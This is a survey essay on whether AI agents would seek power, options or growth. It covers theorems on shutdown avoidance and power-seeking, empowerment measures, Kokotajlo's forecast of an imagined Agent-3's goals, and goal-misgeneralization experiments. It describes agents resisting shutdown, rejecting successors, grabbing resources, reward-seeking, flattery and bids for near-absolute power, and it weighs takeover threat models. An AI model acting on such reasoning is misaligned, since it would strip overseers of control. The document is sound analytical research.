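**Preserving its desires.** Sia can change its desires or keep them before choosing between a and b. If it changes them, it will certainly choose a. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever it now likes better. Sia is comparing one world, in which it has changed and gets a, with the better of two worlds in which it hasn't changed. If the values Sia assigns to these three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow thinks the same mechanism would work in many other decisions, but not all.

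**Keeping more choices.** If someone offers Sia ten different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one, the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best. Sia therefore usually waits, which keeps the other nine available. The shutdown example relies on the same reasoning.

Gallow warns that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. Each time Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible plans than the safe option, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. A real bias can also be small. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

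### Whether the route matters as much as the result

Gallow's assumption that the numbers an agent assigns to different worlds are independent is hard to accept. A paperclip maker cares about the number of paperclips, so it gives almost the same value to any two worlds that contain a billion of them, and if you know how much it likes one, you know roughly how much it likes the other. The same is true of nearly every goal that anyone has described, including calculating pi and delivering milk. Independent numbers almost never produce agents like these, because they make a typical Sia care as much about whether a door opened at noon or a second later as about whether humanity survives.

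In Gallow's model, some agents turn down useful things because the route to an outcome matters as much, on average, as the outcome itself. Suppose Sia can accept outcome a, or take resources that let it choose among a, b and c. If it cares only about the outcome, it can't lose by taking the resources, and it gains in the two thirds of cases where b or c is best. But if getting a with the resources and getting a without them are separate worlds, each valued independently, a quarter of random agents will refuse the resources.

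Treating the numbers as independent is an assumption about Sia's desires, just as linking them would be. Gallow could reply that ignorance gives us no right to assume a link, but the same ignorance means we don't know that the numbers are independent. Tarsney therefore leaves independence out of his definition of a random utility function. He assumes only that no outcome has an advantage over another, that no utility function is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

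Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. The agent cares only about the outcomes, not the path to them. Its strategy determines the probability of each outcome, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. A position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in several ways and asks, for each definition, whether an agent with randomly chosen goals would choose the more powerful position.

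If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits, because a living agent can usually, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened after its death. Free information also fits, since the agent can always ignore it. If the position lets the agent do a little better whatever it wants, every agent with any preferences will choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Extra money, energy or computing power may come close to this.

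In real choices, gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney therefore also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. Being able to choose either a or b for certain gives an agent more control than a coin flip between c and d, and an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the choice. But an agent that likes both c and d better than a and b will take the coin flip.

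Tarsney proves that no such ranking can cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, which leaves one sixth for each of the rest.

| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of making one outcome more likely |
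|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We can't tell which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

### A chance of nearly absolute power

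The ranking problem does not arise for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals still knows that nothing could be worth more to it. Lesser power is harder to judge, because its value depends on whether it lets the agent bring about the outcomes it cares about.

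Suppose that an agent's best outcome has a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0, and that a bid for absolute power brings the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. If the agent's expected value without a bid is 0.2, it will make the bid whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If success would bring less power, and an expected value of only 0.4, the agent needs a chance above 50 per cent. An agent whose expected value is already 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent, even for absolute power.

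Perfect control is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that is far more capable than everyone else and not already satisfied. In a world like the present one, even the strongest agents can't hope for nearly absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and may rule out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. What an agent does then depends much more on its particular goals, and the theorems are little help in predicting it.

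An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't yield, one can get what it wants only if the others can't stop it.

### From useful to catastrophic

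Thorstad accepts that power would be useful to many agents, but he thinks arguments for catastrophe need much more. He separates what would help an agent (*Goal Realization*) from what it would pursue (*Goal Pursuit*). He also identifies a stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

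Most people pursue money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because an attempt would be unlikely to succeed and partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

The theorem closest to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, because their agent strips the region where people live of its resources. It does so only if taking them uses up few resources and it cares less about the region than about what it gains elsewhere. Someone who would never rob a bank, as in Thorstad's example, doesn't meet the second condition. Tarsney's theorems don't imply that he would rob one either. More money would widen the range of lotteries open to him if he gave up no options to get it, but robbing a bank removes every outcome in which he hasn't robbed one.

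Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that a far-sighted agent would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The objection is sound. To get from avoiding shutdown to disempowerment, one would have to show that people were likely to switch the agent off and that taking away their power was the best way to prevent it. The theorem can't establish either premise, because it is about states and rewards in general.

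His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If staying on leads to three outcomes and Dreamland contains nine, the best of the twelve lies in Dreamland for three quarters of random goals. By the same counting as before, most agents would go to Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But a sensible agent might see no real difference between counting sheep in one state and in another, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

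The second answer is more plausible. It counts against any estimate that depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes, including the figure of three quarters, but not against the argument from inclusion. An agent that can go to Dreamland whenever it likes loses nothing in the long run by staying out for now, however many states Dreamland has. Likewise, an agent that can switch itself off later loses little by staying on, unless it wants to be off soon.

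Thorstad's third objection is that people aren't motivated by rearranged versions of their values. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that far more rearrangements favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

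This is convincing when we know something about an agent's values or how it was trained. It is less convincing when the people who built the agent can't tell what it values, since counting rearrangements is one way to express that kind of ignorance. Turner and colleagues are considering this case when they mention future systems whose details nobody knows yet. The count is a poor forecast if training usually produces roughly the intended goals, and a better one if training often goes wrong in unpredictable ways. Tarsney adds that precision may not matter much for safety, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

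### Power stays a means in every proof

None of these theorems shows that an agent would come to want power for its own sake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent scores the states of regions but not its stock of resources, so energy left over at the end is worthless to it. In the shutdown example, three quarters of random agents stay on, each because it can reach its favorite outcome only by staying on. It would stay on just as readily if the other two outcomes were removed, whereas an agent that valued its freedom for its own sake would mind losing them. POWER is an average that an observer calculates over many possible goals, while each agent has one goal and gets no reward for having POWER.

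An agent with randomly chosen goals could want power as an end. Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions for non-instrumental reasons, and says that under total ignorance such an agent is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. Random choice therefore gives no reason to expect more agents that like power for its own sake than agents that dislike it, even though both kinds may often have a use for it.

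The proofs also don't describe any way for a means to become an end. Turner and colleagues fix the agent's goals before its first choice, as does Tarsney. Gallow lets Sia change its desires but finds that it will more often keep them. Given that result, an agent that began by wanting power only to make paperclips would have some reason to avoid coming to want power for its own sake.

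## An agent designed to seek options or growth

Turner's and Tarsney's agents keep their options open only because one option may turn out to be what they want. A designer can instead make having options the objective, with no further goal. Researchers have built small simulated agents of this kind since the mid-2000s, and some writers want growth to play a similar role in a superintelligent agent. Such an agent would value freedom or growth for its own sake because its designer gave it that goal. It is less clear what the agent would do and why anyone would want one.

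### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one objective that would suit any animal or robot, so that programmers would not need to write a new one for each task. They noticed that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets people do more things, and players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. In each case, an individual gains the ability to do many different things if it wants to, and they called their measure of this ability empowerment.

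The measure comes from the theory of communication. The agent's actions are the message, the world is a noisy telephone line, and the agent's later sensor reading is what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the channel capacity of this line, which is the largest amount of information that could get through:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂( p(s|a) / p(s) )

Here a is a sequence of actions, s is the sensor reading that follows, and p(a) is how often the agent takes each sequence. The probability of a reading after a given sequence is p(s|a), and its overall probability, given p(a), is p(s). The sum runs over all sequences and readings, and gives the average information, in bits, that a reading carries about the actions. The formula uses the p(a) that makes this sum largest, so its value depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

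If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a grid senses its own position and can either stay put or move one step in any of four directions. In open space it can reach five cells in one step, counting the one it is already in, but in a corner it can reach only three.

| Steps ahead | Open space | Corner |
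|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

Empowerment also requires that the agent's actions affect the results. If a wind carried the agent to one of the five cells at random, whichever move it chose, its empowerment would be zero, even though it could still end up in any of them. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so a dead agent has zero empowerment too. Empowerment makes no reference to goals, whereas Turner and colleagues' POWER averages over many possible goals.

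### Freedom without conquest

An empowerment-seeking agent usually calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and picks the state with the most. If it is in the corner of a grid, it moves out. In the middle of an endless empty grid, every cell has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to move, whereas an agent that valued expansion would keep going.

Objects change this. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid, let the agent sense the box's position, and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. In open space the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A box that it can't move lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that it can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. An agent that can't see the pushable box gains nothing from it. The agent therefore has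 a reason to take control of things that it can rearrange and observe, but no reason to control anything that it can't reach in five steps.

The agent's empowerment also has a maximum of 11.6 bits, however many boxes surround it, because five possible moves at each of five steps allow only 3,125 sequences. But an agent that could add limbs, or machines under its control, would raise this limit with each addition. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that the measure's values remain comparable even after an agent has completely changed its body. A superintelligence that had this objective and could extend itself would have no point at which to stop.

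The logarithm makes such an agent cautious. Suppose it can reach 13 cells and is offered a coin toss that kills it if it loses. If it maximizes expected empowerment, it takes the bet only if winning would let it reach more than 169 cells (7.40 bits). An agent that simply counted cells, with death as a single state, would take the bet if winning gave it 26. The caution is weaker when the risk is small. With a million reachable states and a 1 per cent risk of death, the empowerment maximizer would accept if success gave it about 15 per cent more states.

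An agent designed to seek options might never use the ones it gains. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and expect most people to say yes even if they have no bottle to open. An agent that wanted only empowerment would take the corkscrew but might leave every bottle shut, because an open bottle can't be sealed again. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also distinguishes what an agent may change from what it does change. Klyubin and colleagues recommend keeping one's options open, "everything else being equal", as a good rule for someone who doesn't know what to do. An agent with no other goal would never have a reason to stop keeping its options open and choose one.

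Such an agent would resist shutdown, because shutdown would leave it without options. It would also reject a more capable successor, since the formula connects its own actions with its own sensors. It would object to outside control only when that control could stop it. The calculation assumes that the agent is free to take any action it is physically able to take, so a locked door lowers its empowerment but an order it could disobey doesn't.

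### Whether it would remove other agents

An agent has little influence over an unpredictable neighbour, as with the wind, but it can influence one that responds reliably, much as it can push a box. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv tested this in 2007, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, with two agents on a small grid whose edges wrapped around. The agents could not overlap, so each sometimes blocked the other. As their bodies got larger and they blocked each other more often, empowerment rose at first, then fell when they could hardly move. It also rose when each agent could sense more of the other's position.

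This suggests that an option-seeker would sometimes prefer company, but the result is partly due to the set-up. The measure did not account for where an agent started. The grid wrapped around and all starting points were equally likely, so an agent that met no obstacle was equally likely to finish anywhere, whichever way it moved. An agent on its own would therefore have had no empowerment, and any neighbour that affected its movements could only have increased its empowerment.

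In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave several agents empowerment as their only objective. In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two motorized pendulums, and each sought influence over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When they were closer in strength, both could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated the other. In another version, one pendulum maximized its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner could then get upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

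The stronger pendulum held the other down because this gave it more control over its own angle. Neither pendulum's objective rewarded dominance, and the stronger one's put no value on the other's options. In the model, other agents' actions count only as noise, so an agent would never be worse off for suppressing them, all else equal. Shah and colleagues leave influence over other agents to future work.

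The agents in these simulations look ahead about a second, and the results are little evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people. They give limited support to Gallow's suggestion that an agent that likes options might want others to interact with. But an agent could want people around and still control them. By this measure, people would be worth more to the agent if they did whatever it wanted than if they did as they liked.

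### Curiosity and endless novelty

Curiosity is a different objective from empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe the artificial curiosity that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, in which an agent's reward depends on how boring its surroundings are to learn about. The agent avoids both what it can predict completely and what is purely random. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed for exploration, since an agent with plenty of empowerment is content even if it knows little about its environment. However, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) connects empowerment with exploration.

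A powerful agent that seeks options would have more reason to keep a planet once it understood the planet thoroughly, because it could then control it better. A curious agent with the same understanding would have nothing left to learn there. It might expand indefinitely in search of new things to study, but it would want land and energy only as means to learning.

A television showing random static is a standard problem case for agents designed to be curious. An agent rewarded for surprise alone could watch it forever, because it can never predict the next picture. An agent rewarded for learning would lose interest once it learned that the pictures were random.

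Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, use the same television to explain what they mean by an open-ended system. Such a system produces a series of things, such as designs, proofs or strategies, that an observer finds both novel and learnable. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and E is the average over chance, there are two conditions:

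- **Novelty:** for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- **Learnability:** if t′ is later than t but before T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series makes any given item easier to predict.

Television static fails the first condition because after a while it gets no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one.

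Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it has to keep finding solutions that no human could. They also doubt that a fixed dataset collected in advance could teach a system to do this. The system would have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

This claim is about what a system produces and has no direct bearing on what the system wants. One of the paper's examples is AlphaGo, which kept finding strategies during training that beat human experts and that the experts could learn from. By the paper's definition it was open-ended for a human observer, although its purpose was to win at Go. Whether something counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from them, or for an alien that already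 knew all about aircraft. The designer's motives would be the same in all three cases. So even if superintelligence requires open-endedness, an agent that wanted only to make paperclips could meet the requirement by endlessly inventing better ways to make them.

### Growth as a motive

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) use a similar phrase for something else. They object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, because the definition starts with an agent that already has goals and ignores how the agent and its goals arose. In their view, general intelligence begins when problems form, before anyone solves them.

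Weinbaum and Veitas call this process individuation. Many separate elements interact, some begin to coordinate, and a group with its own boundary and values gradually forms. For example, people in a crowd who speak different languages will drift towards those they can understand. They suggest measuring the intelligence of the process by combining how closely the parts affect one another with how many different things the whole can do. The first is low in a crowd of strangers who ignore one another, and the second is low when everyone in the crowd does the same thing.

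Open-ended intelligence in this sense happens to a population of elements. Weinbaum and Veitas don't propose it as a goal for an agent. They consider a universal goal absurd, because any action that served one part of it would harm another.

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes two goals for an agent. The first is to survive as a robust and distinct individual, which he calls individuation, while also growing into something broader that its present self could not comprehend, which he calls self-transcendence. The second is to enable all other systems to do the same. He connects these goals with joy, growth and choice, three values he has long defended. An agent with these goals would value growth for its own sake, and also something close to autonomy, since by choice he means being a source of causes.

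Goertzel admits that the goals of staying oneself and becoming something incomprehensible conflict. He proposes that the agent reason with paraconsistent logic, in which a statement can be both true and false without making every other statement true. He thinks "Future me is the same as past me" is such a statement for anyone who is really developing. This logic lets an agent hold both goals without absurdity, but it doesn't determine how much of itself the agent should risk for a given amount of growth.

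Goertzel argues that such a mind would never fill the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy it as an individual without turning it into anything greater. This is a good argument about minds with his two goals, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have them. He allows that a paperclip maximizer may be possible, though he would compare it to an atom bomb and would not call it a general intelligence. His disagreement with Bostrom here is partly about the word "intelligence", and adopting Goertzel's usage would not make the machine any less dangerous. He adds that if the universe tends to favour open-ended minds, this tendency would work like an immune system against paperclip makers, but he gives little reason to believe the tendency exists.

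Goertzel's kind of growth also differs from steadily gaining resources. Each version of the mind creates the next with only a crude idea of what it will be like, and Goertzel thinks nobody can generally foresee which goals it will seem to pursue afterwards, so a mind that began with a love of growth might lose it. An agent that wanted ever more territory and protected that goal would have reason to refuse the transformations Goertzel recommends.

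### Who would build one

Most researchers who work with empowerment want it for a practical reason, so the agent's final goal is a means for its designer. Salge and colleagues point out that a robot that seeks options avoids getting stuck, and that empowerment has helped simulated agents balance poles and find central places in mazes. Shah and colleagues suggest using it to bring a group of agents into a position from which someone can easily direct them to a task. *C-STEP* (2026) adapts the measure for safe reinforcement learning in mobile agents.

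Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek a state its owner wants if that state offers few options. A delivery robot of this kind would hand over the parcel only if doing so left it with more options than keeping it. Calculating empowerment exactly also takes a great deal of computation, so designers mostly rely on approximations. A company that needs a job done would have more use for empowerment as one part of a system than as the whole objective of a superintelligence.

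Designers could also choose a variant of empowerment that doesn't favour the machine's own expansion. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) considers empowerment per joule, and an agent that maximized this ratio might do best by staying small. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a human who shares an environment with a robot. Like the helpful pendulum, a robot that maximized the human's empowerment would value that person's freedom for its own sake.

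Goertzel has a different reason, which is that he thinks open-ended minds are better. He leads SingularityNET, which aims to develop beneficial AI on a decentralized network. He expects such networks are more likely to produce open-ended minds than companies or governments with narrower aims. He also says most of the field is doing something else.

### Which kind of growth

An agent that wants only growth or options has no reason to prefer one kind to another. With 20 switches, each of which turns a lamp on or off, it can choose among about a million patterns of light. That choice amounts to 20 bits, and a choice among a million different lives amounts to about the same. The agent would therefore be indifferent between the two, although most people would prefer the choice of lives.

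This doesn't show that such an agent couldn't exist, since it could settle ties at random, but it suggests that growth alone would be a poor guide to anything people care about. Hughes and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem. A system left to explore all of mathematics, or all possible proteins, might spend its effort on obscure theorems or useless proteins. They want people to steer it towards interesting and useful results, in which case human preferences determine the direction of growth.

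Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that an agent doesn't need to have its preferences before it starts growing. They compare values to prices in a large market, where sellers may start by asking very different prices for the same thing, but the prices converge as buyers and sellers exchange information. An agent's values could likewise conflict at first and settle as it develops. Goertzel's goals also narrow the choice, because growth that destroyed the individual or kept others from growing would count against them.

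The reply explains how a growing agent might come to prefer some kinds of growth, but the agent would then be choosing by those new preferences, and growth would no longer be its only final goal. The market comparison also presupposes preferences, since buyers already want things when they enter a market. People might not like the values that emerged, either. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that what open-ended intelligence produces seems unpredictable and therefore hard to put to a useful purpose.

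In the simulations, designers determine how the agent behaves when they choose what it can sense and how far ahead it looks. Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents. Each agent controlled its own turning, and its only objective was to have influence over its own heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. They contrast this with a 2019 experiment by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent maximized the number of different views it could reach. Those agents also kept their options open, but they stayed together and flew in the same direction.

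## An agent shaped by training: which goals would remain

Klyubin and colleagues could write empowerment into their simulated agents as the objective, but nobody can write a goal into a large neural network this way. Developers choose what to reward, training adjusts the network until it earns more reward, and whatever goals the network then has are a by-product. An agent could therefore come to value growth for its own sake without anyone intending it, if caring about growth helped it earn reward during training.

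### Agent-3

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, tries to predict the goals of Agent-3, an imaginary system from the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a company automates its own AI research and runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which does the work of a human research engineer ten times faster and more cheaply.

Like the agents of late 2024, Agent-3 takes in text and images and produces text, mouse clicks and key presses. It also passes long lists of numbers to its later self and other copies of itself, as a kind of memory that people can't read.

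Agent-3 starts as a language model trained to predict the next piece of internet text. The company then trains it on video games, maths and coding problems, computer tasks, and records of earlier versions doing AI research. Almost all scoring is automatic, and other AI systems judge attempts at tasks that have no checkable answer. A document called the Spec, written mostly by human researchers, sets out how Agent-3 should behave, but it matters for only a small part of the training. About 95 per cent of the research effort and experimental computing power goes into making the system more capable.

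### What the developers asked for

The most straightforward prediction is that Agent-3 will follow the Spec. If the Spec describes a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the company would get one. But the scorers make mistakes, and if they score an answer that only looks honest higher than an honest one, training favours looking honest.

Agent-3 might instead do what its developers meant, even where the Spec words it badly. It understands human intentions at least as well as a person does. But it could understand them without sharing them, and the hundreds of employees involved don't all intend the same thing. Their intentions also affect training only indirectly, through the Spec and then the scoring.

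Kokotajlo gives more weight to a distorted version of either. Suppose the Spec requires Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, while most of its training consists of daily work for the company. If it considered whether humanity would be better off with slower AI progress, it would get less work done, and anyone who noticed would probably treat this as a bug. Training therefore favours an Agent-3 that believes the company's work is good for humanity. Kokotajlo is unsure about this prediction because an AI whose goals had gone wrong might no longer think about them in the Spec's terms.

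In all of these cases, growth would be a means to other goals, unless the Spec listed it as an end in itself. An agent that equated humanity's interests with the company's success could still expand a great deal. It would lose its reason to expand only if it changed its mind about what was good for humanity.

### Reward

Agent-3 might also come to want the reward itself. An agent that wants anything else will sometimes get less reward than one that cares only about reward, and each time this happens, training pushes it towards caring about reward.

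Kokotajlo replies that such conflicts may be rare in training, which has only a finite number of steps. He adds that most people don't care above all about whatever reinforces behaviour in their brains, although heroin addicts come close. He also suggests that the company's safety team could set traps in which Agent-3 can earn a high score by plainly violating the Spec, and see whether it does so.

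It's unclear what a reward-seeker would do once training had ended. It might try to take control of the scoring, or it might keep doing what would have scored well. Its interest in expansion would depend on how far ahead it looked. An agent that cared only about its score on the present task would have no use for a factory that takes ten years to build. One that wanted a high score forever would have the reasons Bostrom gives for gathering resources and building defences, but it would value those resources and defences only for the sake of the score.

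### Proxies and the remaining possibilities

A proxy here is a goal that correlates with reward during training but can stop doing so later. Kokotajlo imagines that Agent-3 spends its early training on thousands of video games and comes to like rising scores. If someone later added a score counter to its office chat program, the counter would distract it from its work.

Convergent means, such as knowledge and resources, are proxies that work in a very wide range of situations. Agent-3 might therefore develop curiosity, a drive to accumulate resources, or something like boredom, since breaking out of a repetitive situation is often useful. Kokotajlo says explicitly that he means final goals, but he gives two objections. The goals in the Spec would also correlate with reward, so training might produce those instead. And convergent means are a rather specific subset of the proxies that training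 could produce.

Kokotajlo's last category covers everything else. Agent-3 might copy the AIs of science fiction, or reason its way to an ideology as some people do. It might discover an objective morality, if there is one, and follow it. It might also have whichever goal is simplest, because almost any goal would give it a reason to do well in training. Kokotajlo finds it hard to tell a plausible story for most specific goals in this category.

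These goals could also combine. An agent might weigh two goals against each other in every situation, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity. Or it might switch between them, like a company that pursues profit until disaster strikes nearby, then stops pursuing it to help. A company that weighed profit against disaster relief would also donate to relief efforts elsewhere.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. More than one kind could be prominent at once, so the figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

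| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies or convergent means | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| A mixture that switches with the situation | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A mixture that weighs goals together | 40% | 90% | 80% |

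The forecasters say they are extremely uncertain, and their estimates for reward range from 5 to 50 per cent. They give no separate figure for convergent means. Larsen's 80 per cent would also cover an Agent-3 that valued score counters, so it is not the chance that Agent-3 would value growth for its own sake. In the scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of the Spec. Training distorts the Spec more in its successor, Agent-4, which ends up with proxies and convergent means as goals.

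### Keys and chests

Small agents have already gone wrong in roughly this way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses up one key to open each chest. The agent was rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

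The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed at the top of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys appear more often than rewards, which makes them easier to learn from. Its training also did little to correct this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar game in which most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake collects them a little too early in these levels but still opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests,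 it makes long detours that lower its score.

The agent kept collecting keys even when extra keys had no further use, which suggests that it wanted them for their own sake. But it may only have learned a rule, "pick up keys", that had always worked. Langosco and colleagues infer goals from behaviour and acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

Another of their experiments shows that the word "goal" fits such an agent only loosely. In a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run there and ignored coins that were later placed elsewhere. One part of its network chose actions and another estimated future reward. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so no single goal explained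 both parts of the network.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find them anywhere in the level.

An agent is more likely to keep treating something as only a means if its training includes enough cases in which that thing is useless. A company can easily set tasks in which extra computing power costs more than it is worth, but it can't give an agent thousands of real chances to seize a power grid, and a very capable agent might recognize the simulated ones. The agent's behavior in training would then be weak evidence of whether its interest in resources had a limit.

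### When the reason drops out

Kokotajlo describes how the same thing might happen in a system that can plan. At first, Agent-3 gathers information, accumulates resources and flatters people because it has worked out that this makes it more helpful. Working this out every time takes computation and occasionally hinders Agent-3. If accumulating resources nearly always helps, training gradually weakens this reasoning until Agent-3 hardly ever does it but still accumulates resources. Kokotajlo thinks resources would then be a final goal, perhaps at first only in some circumstances.

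Tenen's account partly supports him, since it distinguishes final from instrumental valuing by the agent's reasons, and here the old reason no longer plays a part. But the agent may be able to recover that reason. A commuter who has stopped thinking about why she takes a certain road will still take another when it closes. Agent-3's gathering of resources is only a habit if it would stop once they plainly did no good, and is better described as a final goal if it would carry on anyway.

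Kokotajlo also describes an intermediate case, in which the agent has a strong bias towards keeping its options open. The agent regards this bias as a rule of thumb that serves its official goals, and drops it only when the two obviously conflict. In ordinary conditions, it would behave much like an agent that valued options for their own sake.

Alex Turner, lead author of the 2021 theorems about shutdown, makes a similar argument in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, written under his online name, TurnTrout. He suggests that agents might want power for its own sake as well as a means to other goals. Training strengthens whatever reliably completes tasks, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training will repeatedly strengthen the parts of the network that seek power. Turner concludes that there is a decent chance these parts will come to seek power for the AI itself and not only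 for its user.

One reader replied that this still sounded instrumental, since an agent for which power had usually worked might seek too much of it without valuing it as an end. The reply is fair because the argument conflates two changes. An agent could want power for its own use rather than its user's and still want it only to make paperclips. For power to become a final goal, the agent would also have to keep seeking it when it no longer helped with anything else. A history of useful power-seeking makes that possible but not certain.

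### Paying for the means

In the keys game, the researchers rewarded only the chests. Developers often reward useful means as well, which is called reward shaping. For example, rewarding an agent only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice, because a beginner almost never wins and so has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore commonly reward exploring and gathering resources too. *From Diamond Mining to Open-World Survival* describes a Minecraft agent that learned to survive through shaped rewards and training in stages, and reports that the agent sometimes acquired goals its developers hadn't intended.

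Some critics of the orthogonality thesis draw a wider lesson from Minecraft. Even if an agent could have almost any goal, a training method may produce much more capable agents with some goals than with others, and goals that include useful means may be among the best for this. Langosco and colleagues cite a similar earlier result, that agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it.

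This doesn't contradict Arbital's argument about curiosity, which applies to an agent that, unlike a beginner, can already see what exploring is good for. If a superintelligence did value growth for its own sake, that value might be left over from a time when it knew too little to see why growth was useful.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it, and so reward means as well as ends. In a simple example they construct, even a slight mixture leads to very poor results, judged by what people want.

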